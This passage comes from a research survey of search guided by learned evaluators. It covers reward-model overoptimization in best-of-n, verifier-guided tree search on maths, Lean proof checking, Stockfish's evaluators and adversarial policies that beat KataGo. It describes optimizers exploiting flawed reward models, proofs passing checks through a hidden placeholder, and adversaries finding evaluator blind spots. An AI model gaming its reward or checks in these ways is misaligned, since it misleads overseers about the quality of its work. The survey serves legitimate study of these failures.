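The results for individual tasks agree across studies. On Cube, Min and colleagues found goal distance uninformative with all five kinds of world model, and the critic in *Reinforced Planning* always beat it. On Reacher, goal distance ranked real outcomes almost perfectly for the model that Min and colleagues studied most closely, and the critic usually made planning worse. On PushT, scoring real outcomes instead of predicted ones improved the ranking for all five kinds of model, so prediction errors are a plausible cause of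 Chen's two failures, though the evaluator was also imperfect.

An evaluator can also give bad scores that the planner does not exploit. In the tests by Alrasheed and colleagues, goal distance mostly gave distant plans similar scores, so the planner had little to guide it. In Singh's two-room task, the score could improve as the planner moved away from the goal. This is full exploitation of the evaluator, and the overestimated values in TD-MPC have the same effect. Liu and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of search making a plan look better without improving it, but their optimizer was exploiting the world model.

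## Experiments with best-of-n and tree search over reward models

A simulator can execute any plan and measure the result. Most requests to a chatbot have no such test, and asking people to judge thousands of answers is expensive. Researchers who study search over text therefore need a stand-in for the true value of an answer. Some use a large reward model in place of human judges. Others use mathematics problems with known answers, or theorems whose proofs a computer can check.

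### From pairwise preferences to a score

A reward model usually starts out as a language model. Developers remove its output layer, which predicts the next word, and add one that produces a single number $r(x, y)$ for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, each with a label for the one that a person preferred. The standard assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, is that the probability of preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

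$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the preferred answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 2.5, the formula gives the recorded choice a probability of only 38%, so the update raises the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

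*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Adding 10 to every score would leave the predicted preference probabilities unchanged. The added amount could even vary from prompt to prompt, because training never compares answers to different prompts. This doesn't affect best-of-n, which only ranks answers to one prompt. But an overseer can't treat the score as an absolute grade. This kind of training provides no basis for a rule such as "return nothing if the best answer scores below 1."

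### A gold model in place of human judges

The usual reference point for this research is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI (2022). In their experiment, a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges. They used it to label pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then used each proxy to pick the best of $n$ answers from a language model, and scored the chosen answers with the gold model. As $n$ grew, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

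They measured search pressure by the KL divergence of the returned answers from the language model's original distribution. For best-of-n this depends only on $n$:

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}, \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

The gold score, counted from the average of an ordinary answer, fitted the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ and is back at zero when $d$ is twice that. Gao and colleagues chose this form from results up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$, where its predictions held.

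The gold score can fall gently after its peak because $d$ grows so slowly with $n$. The value of $d$ is 1.2 at $n = 10$, 2.4 at $n = 1{,}000$ and 3.2 at $n = 60{,}000$. If a proxy's gold score peaks at $n = 1{,}000$, the formula implies that taking sixty times as many samples loses only about 9% of the gain. With a weak proxy whose gold score peaks at $n = 10$, the whole gain is gone by about $n = 740$, and the returned answers are then no better than a random pick.

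Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and reached higher gold scores. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

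Independent, normally distributed errors would not produce such a fall. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that strong selection favours answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Heavy-tailed errors could also produce a fall, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

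The experiment also optimized the same proxies with reinforcement learning. The gold score again rose and then fell, but at much larger KL divergences, so KL can't be used to compare the pressure that different optimizers apply. A more basic limitation is that the experiment treated the gold model's preferences as true by definition. It measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model's labels, but not any gap between those labels and what people want.

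### Later measurements with larger models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of data, but Aouad and colleagues found that the peak gold score rises roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Over the 500-fold range of $M$ they tested, $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by only 40%.

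They also derived a limit of this form. Suppose that true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, that a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, and that the returned answers may diverge from the original distribution by at most $K$. Then no method can raise the average reward by more than

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and nothing in the data distinguishes one unseen answer from another. A system can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant answer it has data on, and the best of $m$ normal draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log m}$ above average. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(1 + 2pM)$, the limit stops rising, and further search can only add risk.

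The formula fits well, with an $R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.99 with noise-free labels and about 0.95 to 0.96 with noisy ones. For the smallest proxies, though, plain $\log M$ fits equally well. The theory explains why the gains level off, but it doesn't predict how fast the gold score falls after its peak.

Gao and colleagues had weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on test data hold up equally well under optimisation. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, later found a case where the evaluators with lower test accuracy were usually better to train against. Their evaluators were language models that compare two stories. "Thinking" judges write out their reasoning before the verdict, and "answer-only" judges give the verdict immediately. The thinking judges were more accurate at every size, as measured against the labels of a 32-billion-parameter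 gold judge. But when Raychev and colleagues trained story-writing models on the judges' verdicts, the answer-only judges led to a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons.

In one run with a thinking judge, the writer's gold Elo rating climbed to 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 that a writer reached with an untrained thinking judge. The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, and the gold judge was an answer-only model. A follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The experiment also used training rather than best-of-n. Still, the result fits the finding by You et al. that a world model's held-out error poorly predicted planning success.

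### Searching over partial solutions

Best-of-n scores an answer only when it is complete. Mathematics problems often need many steps, and one early mistake can spoil everything after it, so several methods score the solution while the language model is still writing. Step-level beam search is one of the simplest:

1. The language model writes $K$ candidates for the first step.
2. A verifier scores each one.
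3. The optimizer keeps the $b$ best and discards the rest.
4. The language model writes $K/b$ continuations of each survivor, which makes $K$ candidates again.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until $b$ solutions are complete.

With $K = 64$ and $b = 8$, each surviving path gets eight continuations. The optimizer never returns to a path it has discarded, even if all the others are dead ends.

Monte Carlo tree search can return to a neglected branch. Each round has four phases. The optimizer walks down the tree to a promising point, the language model adds new steps there, a rollout completes the solution, and the resulting score goes back up the tree to update the average of every branch on the path. During the walk, a common rule is to take the step $a$ that maximises

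$$Q(s, a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s, a)}},$$

as Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, set out. $Q(s, a)$ is the average score of solutions that took step $a$ from the partial solution $s$, $N(s)$ and $N(s, a)$ count visits, and $c$ sets how much the search explores. Suppose $c = 1$ and the search has visited $s$ 20 times. One branch has had 16 visits and averages 0.7, and another has had 4 visits and averages 0.5. The formula gives 1.13 for the first and 1.37 for the second, so the search tries the weaker-looking branch next.

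Verifiers for partial solutions come in two main kinds. An outcome-supervised verifier predicts the chance that the solution will end in the right answer. To train one, developers sample many complete solutions, label each only by whether its final answer is correct, and teach the network to predict that label from the beginning of the solution. A process verifier judges whether each step is correct, so training it requires labels for individual steps.

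Process and outcome verifiers can disagree about a step. If a problem asks for the area of a triangle and the solution starts by correctly computing the perimeter, a process verifier should approve the step, while an outcome verifier may give it a lower score because it is a detour. The distinction is less sharp in practice. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that a large reward model trained on outcomes was better at finding faulty steps than some process models.

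### Beam search against repeated sampling

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared verifier-guided beam search with repeated sampling, in which the language model writes independent solutions with no verifier. They tested two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on school-level word problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH, which have five levels of difficulty. Each verifier started as a copy of the language model whose solutions it would judge. In two extra tests, they left level 4 or level 5 of MATH out of the training data and tested DeepSeekMath on the missing level.

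They matched the methods by sample size, the number of complete solutions each returns. For beam search this number is $b$, and each surviving path gets eight candidates at every step. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one returned solution is correct. The table gives beam search's lead over repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath on MATH.

| Verifier | Sample size | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 4, untrained | Level 5, untrained |
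|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 | +14.1 | +1.2 |
| Outcome | 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 | −25.8 | −32.8 |
| Process | 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 | +8.1 | +5.0 |
| Process | 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 | −46.1 | −39.1 |

Beam search beat repeated sampling in every case with one solution but trailed it in every case with 32, by the most on harder problems, where search ought to be most useful. The same reversal occurred with Mistral. On MATH, repeated sampling caught up with outcome-guided search at 4 solutions. Search's deficits at 32 solutions were smaller on GSM8K, at about 10 points with the outcome verifier and 5 with the process verifier.

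At equal sample sizes, beam search used more computation than repeated sampling because it generated about eight times as much text. This explains some of its lead at a sample size of 1 and makes its deficit at 32 more striking. In a separate test, Yu and colleagues kept eight paths and increased only the number of candidates for those places. Coverage did not improve, and in some cases it fell.

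#### Where the search fails

Yu and colleagues examined why outcome-guided search failed with $K = 64$ and $b = 8$. They had the language model complete each partial solution several times, 4 on GSM8K and 16 on MATH, and called it valid if any completion reached the right answer. If some step had valid candidates but the search kept none of them, they blamed selection. If no candidate was valid, they blamed generation. Selection accounted for 77% to 89% of the failures across six combinations of model and test. Selection failed most often when few candidates were valid.

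The test for validity is lenient, so it probably overstates how many failures are due to selection. On MATH, 64 candidates with 16 completions each give 1,024 chances to reach the right answer, including by luck. Yu and colleagues also didn't repeat the analysis for the process verifier.

Coverage is a demanding measure for beam search because the solutions that survive the search often share their early steps, whereas 32 independent solutions can contain 32 different ideas. If each independent solution has a 10% chance of being right, at least one of the 32 is right 97% of the time. If the beam's 32 solutions are instead near-copies of four ideas, each with a 30% chance, coverage is only 76%, although any one solution from the beam is three times as likely to be right. Part of beam search's deficit in coverage at 32 solutions therefore reflects lost diversity, and a user who sees a single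 answer might still be better off with the beam.

An experiment by Yu and colleagues supports this. They drew the eight surviving candidates at random, with probabilities that depended on the scores, instead of keeping the top eight. At the most random setting the scores hardly mattered, yet the search kept a valid path more often, by 6 points on MATH and 11 points on the levels left out of training. Eight nearly random candidates are more varied than the eight that the verifier scored highest, which may all repeat the same mistake.

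### One returned answer

The accuracy of the answer a user receives is coverage multiplied by selection accuracy, the chance of returning a correct answer when the candidates include one. The review *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) recommends measuring the two separately.

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, measured returned answers on 23 sets of mathematics problems, with a 7-billion-parameter language model and a process reward model of the same size. Lost diversity counts for less on this measure, but tree search still showed no advantage:

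| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8, scored at the last step | 72.7% |
| Beam search | 71.9% |
| Majority vote among 8 answers | 71.4% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Always extending the top-scored partial solution | 46.0% |
| At least one of 8 answers correct | 79.8% |

The differences between best-of-8, beam search and Monte Carlo tree search are not statistically significant, but the two tree methods generated considerably more text. By the review's calculation, best-of-8 returned a correct answer in about 91% of the cases where at least one of its eight samples was correct. The reward model contributed little, since a majority vote, which needs no evaluator, came within 1.3 points.

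Cinquin and colleagues attribute the weakness of tree search to the scores given to unfinished solutions. The process model's score had a correlation of about 0.5 with the correctness of the answer near the end of a solution, but only about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Best-of-n uses one score per solution, taken when the verifier is most reliable, while beam search uses a series of scores that includes the least reliable ones. The bottom method in the table depends most on early scores. The study covers only one pair of models, and it shows that tree search didn't help, not that it did harm.

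### Exact checkers

Some answers can be checked by rule. A unit test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the correct ones. A proof checker checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. If the check never passes a wrong answer, the system returns a correct answer whenever it finds one, so extra attempts can't make the result worse.

Unit tests fall short of this because they try only some inputs. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which drew up to 10,000 samples per problem, notes that they are less comprehensive than proof checkers and can pass wrong programs. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, examined what follows. Suppose each attempt at a problem is right with probability $p$ and is wrong but passes the tests with probability $f$. A system that resamples until something passes returns a right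 answer with probability

$$\frac{p}{p + f},$$

however many attempts it can afford. With $f = 0.03$, this is 91% for a model with $p = 0.3$ and 50% for one with $p = 0.03$. Unlimited attempts therefore don't allow a weak model to match a strong enough one. When wrong programs carried a cost, Stroebl and colleagues often found the best number of attempts to be below 10. Easy problems tend to pass early, and the passes that come later, on harder problems, are more likely to be false.

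Proof checkers come much closer to the ideal. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in the formal language Lean. A network with 3 billion parameters proposes proof steps and estimates how many more are needed, and a tree search uses both outputs to choose which steps to explore. Raising the search budget from 2 minutes to 12 hours on one of Google's AI chips increased the share of problems solved by more than 10 percentage points on two sets of competition problems. Further training on variants of each hard problem added another 15 points but took far more computation.

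AlphaProof's learned value estimates can be wrong, but they only guide the search, and Lean checks whether a proof is valid. If the network overrates a dead end, the search wastes time there but does not return a false proof. *VERITAS* (2026) divides the work similarly. A language model critic scores each partial proof, and Lean accepts or rejects what the search produces. When a proof fails, the search keeps the steps before the error as a new starting point, once Lean has confirmed them. A beam search over ordinary text cannot confirm its partial solutions this way, because it has only a learned verifier's scores to judge them by.

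In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) compared tree search with plain sampling, using the same prover and number of attempts. Their search branches over plans in ordinary language. A plan's reward combines a critic's rating with the share of proof attempts that compile in Lean. On 659 problems from the Putnam university competition, tree search solved 26 with 32 attempts per problem and 36 with 128, while plain sampling solved 18 and 22. The advantage of search grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of what Yu and colleagues found with learned verifiers.

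Other provers get strong results from a fixed check and many attempts. On MiniF2F, a set of school competition problems, *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) solves 93.0% with 2,048 attempts, while an earlier prover solves 92.2% with 8,192. *Reap* (2026), a tree search with a model of only 1.7 billion parameters, solves 79.9% with 32 attempts. In a later survey, Wei and colleagues conclude that tree search works best where a reliable final check exists, and that it typically improves on a single direct answer by 10% to 40% in mathematics and programming.

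Even these checks have gaps. Lean lets a user write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and evaluation software normally compiles each proof and scans it for that word. Vamshi and Yang also listed the axioms used by every proof that compiled. Some proofs from one prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, relied on the placeholder even though the word didn't appear in them. With 32 attempts per problem, the audit removed 4 proofs from plain sampling and 11 from tree search. With 128 attempts, it removed 8 and 19. Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the difference between the two methods to the search procedure. But within each method, the number of false proofs grew with the number of attempts, as one would expect of overrated answers in best-of-n.

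A proof checker also certifies only the statement it receives. *Pythagoras-Prover* counts a proof only if it contains the original statement word for word, because a model could otherwise prove an easier one. The checker cannot verify that the formal statement matches what its author meant. Hubert and colleagues had a language model translate about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements for training AlphaProof. A mistranslation did little harm in training because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the result, but it would matter a great deal to someone who wants an answer to the original question.

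### Newer learned verifiers

Because most tasks have no exact check, much recent work tries to improve the learned verifier. In *Mid-Harness* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model carries out command-line tasks and also judges its own candidate actions. Doubling the candidates from four to eight raised the success rate from 49.3% to 51.0%. With eight candidates, comparing them in pairs instead of all at once raised it to 54.8%, and training the verifier on judgements from a much stronger model raised it to 57.1%. Improving the verifier thus added more than three times as many percentage points as doubling the number of candidates.

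*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) improves the scores without any training. A language model that grades answers usually reports its most likely grade, and on one benchmark this gave two runs the same grade in 27% of comparisons. Kwok and colleagues instead average 20 possible grades, weighted by their probabilities, which removes most ties. In comparisons between a successful and a failed run, this raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%.

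The benefit for the returned answer was smaller. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, a single run solved 76.1%. Selecting a run with the verifier raised this to 78.2%, about a quarter of the improvement possible with perfect selection, which would have solved 84.4%.

The gains also depend heavily on the task. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tested a new verifier on best-of-32, counting only problems with both right and wrong candidates. On Countdown, a number puzzle, the verifier chose a wrong candidate 3.1% of the time, compared with 24.7% for a majority vote. On GSM8K it made little difference. Simple arithmetic can confirm a Countdown solution, so the verifier may have learned something close to an exact check.

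Proofs in ordinary language are much harder to judge. In a preliminary experiment, *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) combined a knockout tournament between proofs with a separate judge and picked a correct proof half the time, while the method without this extra selection never did. *ProofVerifier* (2026) also reports that a learned verifier gave useful guidance on 18 competition problems, each with 48 human-graded proofs. Pools of this size can show that a verifier picks better answers than chance, but not whether its choices would get worse among thousands of candidates, the range in which Gao and colleagues tested their formula.

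## Game programs: records of play and deliberate attacks

The rules of chess and Go determine the result of a game as exactly as Lean determines whether a proof is valid. A game program still needs an evaluator because its search seldom reaches the end of the game. Its developers can measure how good the evaluator is by playing thousands of games, so games are the best place to see how much a better evaluator helps. Games also allow a harsher test, in which an opponent deliberately looks for the evaluator's mistakes.

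### Alpha-beta search in Stockfish

Stockfish, an open-source program that has been among the strongest in chess for years, keeps its two parts clearly separate. A hand-written search follows possible lines of play, and a small neural network scores the positions at their ends. Like Shannon's program, Stockfish assumes that the opponent will choose the reply with the worst score for Stockfish. Alpha-beta search finds the best move under this assumption without scoring every position:

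1. The program examines one of its moves to a fixed depth and passes the scores back up, taking the highest where it is to move and the lowest where the opponent is. Suppose the move comes out at 3.
2. It starts on a second move and finds a reply that holds this move to 2.
3. It drops the second move at once. The remaining replies could only lower the 2, and the first move already guarantees 3.
4. It applies the same reasoning at every level of the tree, for both players, and then searches again one move deeper until its time runs out.

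With 30 legal moves in each position, a search six moves deep (three by each player) has 729 million final positions. If the program examines the best moves first, alpha-beta scores only about 54,000 of them. Alpha-beta returns the same score as the full search, so it neither adds nor removes evaluator errors. Stockfish also has hand-written rules that spend less effort on unpromising moves, and these can make it overlook a good one.

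### A new evaluator for an old search

Until 2020, experts wrote Stockfish's evaluation by hand. Its replacement, NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network), runs fast on an ordinary processor because a move changes only part of the calculation. The developers trained it on millions of positions evaluated by moderately deep searches, so it learned to estimate a search's result directly.

Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* gives the results of matches between the two evaluations. In 60,000 fast games, the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, which is 63% of the points. Chess players express such a result as a difference in Elo rating,

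$$D = 400 \log_{10} \frac{p}{1 - p},$$

where $p$ is the share of points, with a draw counting as half. The network's lead was 93 Elo in these games and 89 in 40,000 longer ones. An early prototype examined only about half as many positions per second as the old program, so better scores more than made up for a large loss of search.

The networks' lead over the hand-written evaluation grew as they improved. *SF wiki exploration* quotes Stockfish's documentation, according to which the hand-written evaluation was about 250 Elo weaker when the developers deleted it in August 2023. With a gap that large, the weaker side scores about 19%. The release notes for Stockfish 19, from September 2026, report a further gain of up to 44 Elo over version 18. Its training used hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a network from Leela, an AlphaZero-type chess program.

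#### How the developers test a network

Volunteers lend computer time to Fishtest, which plays each proposed version of Stockfish against the current one. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* explains how to test a new network. A developer uploads it, changes the name of the default network file in the program, and runs a test with fast games and then one with slower games. Each test compares two hypotheses, that the new version is little or no stronger and that it is stronger by a small set margin, and stops once the results are about 19 times as likely under one as under the other.

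Small improvements therefore take many games to confirm. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0642* (2026) records a network that passed after 32,000 fast and 149,646 slower games. In the slower games it won 38,739 and lost 38,186, a lead of about 1.3 Elo.

The procedure doesn't require anyone to retune the search for a new network, but some tuning helps. The developers credited the strength of Stockfish 12, the first release with NNUE, to the network "and associated tuning of the engine as a whole". Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, put the gain over version 11 at about 130 Elo, though this includes every other improvement between the two releases. A later change isolates the effect of tuning better. Stockfish 16.1 added a second, smaller network for positions that are easily decided, and the two networks at first shared some constants in the evaluation code.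 Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20240715-1138* (2024) records a change that gave each network its own constants, tuned automatically over roughly 100,000 games, and gained about 1 Elo. The developers retired the small network in version 19 because it underperformed in some positions.

Games between two versions of a program give far better evidence about an evaluator than a robotics team can collect, because every game ends in a true result. But they measure average strength against a nearly identical program. If both versions misjudge some kind of position and neither chooses moves that lead to it, a million games may not reveal the error.

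### Search with a learned move prior

AlphaZero-type programs use a larger network with two outputs. For a position $s$, it gives a value $v$, the expected result, and a prior $P(s, a)$, the probability that each move $a$ is the one to play. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, set out the search. It is the Monte Carlo tree search of the previous section with two changes. A new position gets its value and its priors straight from the network, with no rollout, and the walk down the tree takes the move with the highest

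$$Q(s, a) + c\,P(s, a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s, b)}}{1 + N(s, a)},$$

where $Q$, $N$ and $c$ have the same meaning as before. After a set number of visits, the program chooses a move according to the visit counts, usually the most visited one.

The program learns by playing itself. Training adjusts $v$ to predict the game results and the priors to predict the search's visit counts.

The prior saves the search a lot of work, but it can also make it miss a good move. Suppose $c = 2$ and all visits have gone to a move with a prior of 0.5 and an average value of 0.3. Another move has a prior of 0.01 and no visits, and its $Q$ counts as 0. The search first tries this second move after about 320 visits. If its prior were 0.001, that would take about 23,500 visits. Averaging adds to the delay, because one bad result among thousands of good ones barely changes $Q$. Alpha-beta search, by contrast,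 gives the opponent's best reply full weight as soon as it finds it.

#### Contradictions between the two outputs

AlphaZero's training does not force its policy prior and its value estimate to agree. Grupen and colleagues trained it on noughts and crosses, a larger 4×4 version and Connect Four, all games in which they could compute the true result of a position. It soon played noughts and crosses perfectly, but in about 4% of that game's legal positions its value estimate was close to the opposite of the true result. Most of these positions had come up rarely or never in training. In some, the prior favoured a winning move while the value estimate predicted a loss.

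To find such errors in the larger games, they forced the program to play the move it rated lowest, which took it into neglected parts of the game. In 100,000 games, this exposed 10,241 badly misjudged endgame positions on the 4×4 board and 52,768 in Connect Four. They then changed the training so that the program sometimes chose moves by value alone, and added rotated, mirrored or colour-reversed copies of positions. On the same positions, the average squared error fell by 55% and 45% respectively.

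Grupen and colleagues also measured the disagreement directly, as the KL divergence between the search's move probabilities and a second set proportional to $e^{v}$, where $v$ is the value after each move. This measure exaggerates the problem because values lie between −1 and 1. If one move wins and four others lose, and the network values all five moves correctly, the second set still gives the winning move only 65%. A search that correctly assigns that move all its probability then shows a divergence of 0.43, even though neither the search nor the network has made an error. The comparison with true results is better evidence, and it shows that perfect play can coexist with a faulty evaluator, because search and priors compensate for its errors.

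### A program trained to beat KataGo

Grupen and colleagues suggest that such faults may explain why strong Go programs lose to odd strategies, though they didn't test this in Go. The best-known case is KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, which uses AlphaZero-style search. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo.

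The adversary could make only legal moves. Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position, but their method didn't use the network's weights. The adversary began with random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a program in ordinary self-play uses its own network to predict the opponent's moves. An untrained adversary would lose every game to KataGo, so training started against an early, weak version and moved to later versions, and then to versions with more search, as the adversary's win rate rose.

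The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass and end the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. Once KataGo had a hand-written rule against premature passes, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched program, using about 14% of the computation that went into KataGo. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses only shortly before the capture, often one move before. Without search, KataGo lost all 1,048 games. With 4,096 visits per move, at which Wang and colleagues estimate that it is much stronger than the best humans, it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. The adversary otherwise plays Go poorly and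 loses to amateurs.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack unaided by studying the adversary's games. The expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. The expert also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move. Without further training, the adversary beat Leela Zero in only 6.1% of games, so a person who understood the idea could apply it to an unfamiliar program better than the adversary could.

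### An opponent's search and the program's own

KataGo had not corrected this error despite playing an enormous number of games against itself. Its search uses the same network for both sides. That network rates moves that prepare the capture as weak, so the search explores them little. It also rates the positions that follow as won, so the search rarely examines them further. The adversary learned from the final results of games, so it could find positions where KataGo's score differs from the true result.

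Both kinds of search contribute to the defeat. KataGo's search exploits its own network's errors, adding stones to the ring because the network overrates the resulting positions. The adversary creates the positions where this mistake is possible and decides the game. A robot crossing a field has no opponent arranging the ground, so a 97% loss rate can't be used to estimate how often the robot's planner will fail. A chatbot is more exposed, since a user can try many prompts until the reward model overrates a bad answer.

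#### What deeper search can correct

A Go program models the result of each move exactly, so any capture it finds in its search could really happen. Once the search reaches the capture, the network no longer has to predict whether the ring will survive. It only has to score a board without the ring, which it usually does correctly. Shannon's remedy for an unfinished exchange of queens also relied on an exact model. A search over a learned world model lacks this safeguard. In the maze experiment by Liu and colleagues, a longer search kept lowering the predicted distance after the real distance had stopped improving.

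The correction can be very slow. The adversary's win rate against KataGo fell from 97.3% at 4,096 visits to 82% at one million and 72% at ten million, which is roughly 2,400 times as much search. The last two figures come from 50 games each, and the 95% interval for the last runs from about 58% to 84%, so the size of the final drop is uncertain. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

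One possible reason is that a tenfold lower prior can delay a move's first visit more than seventyfold. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about later attacks, the writer Gwern made the related suggestion that the attacks may delay the disaster beyond what the network can foresee, and that the search may then value the crucial line so low that it rarely explores it. Tracing where the search goes wrong in individual games would test this.

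### Attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions taken from the attack. The original adversary soon won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the hardened program, and it began winning again, taking 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined this defence after another year of training and added two of their own. For the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional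 network learns a local rule for whether a group of stones is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings.

Each defence fell to a newly trained adversary:

| Program attacked | Attack | Attacker's win rate (visits per move by the program) |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring | 97% (4,096); 72% (10 million) |
| Hardened KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 91% (512) |
| Hardened KataGo, December 2023 | New ring | 65% (4,096); 27% (65,536) |
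| Hardened KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% (65,536) |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last adversary of the series, ring | 42% (65,536) |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained adversary, ring | 81% (512); 4% (4,096) |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% (65,536) |

The 27% figure comes from *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website with the games. The 91% result is the only one in the table that doesn't depend on a ring. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently because it predicts that it can capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives. The mistake is odd because KataGo trained under that rule, and its network receives the forbidden moves as an input. The attack used 6% as much computation as training KataGo. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold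 for superhuman play at 64 visits, and KataGo was well above it at 512. But the attack is much less effective when KataGo searches more.

KataGo's games against the separately trained adversary are the clearest evidence that search can repair an error. Giving KataGo eight times as many visits cut its loss rate from 81% to 4%. But other ring attacks still worked at 65,536 visits, so a program's resistance to one attack at a given number of visits does not predict its resistance to another.

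Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation. It was harder to get the network to generalise from the rings in its training to others that a human player would handle the same way. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them, so they suggest faster ways of generating varied attacks. They also propose training against a population of different opponents, or updating the program while an attacker is still learning. Their results don't rule out that much more of the same training would work, since each defence increased the computation needed for a successful attack.

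### The match of July 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo two games to one. The expert who learned the ring attack had defeated KataGo years earlier, although PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to do so.

Shin beat KataGo through ordinary play, with a head start. According to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), Shin received a two-stone handicap and began the deciding game 18.5 points ahead, with an estimated 99% chance of winning. Shin had five hours, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) adds that KataGo could not calculate during Shin's turns. Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) attributes Shin's 11.5-point win in the last game to avoiding fights and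 securing territory.

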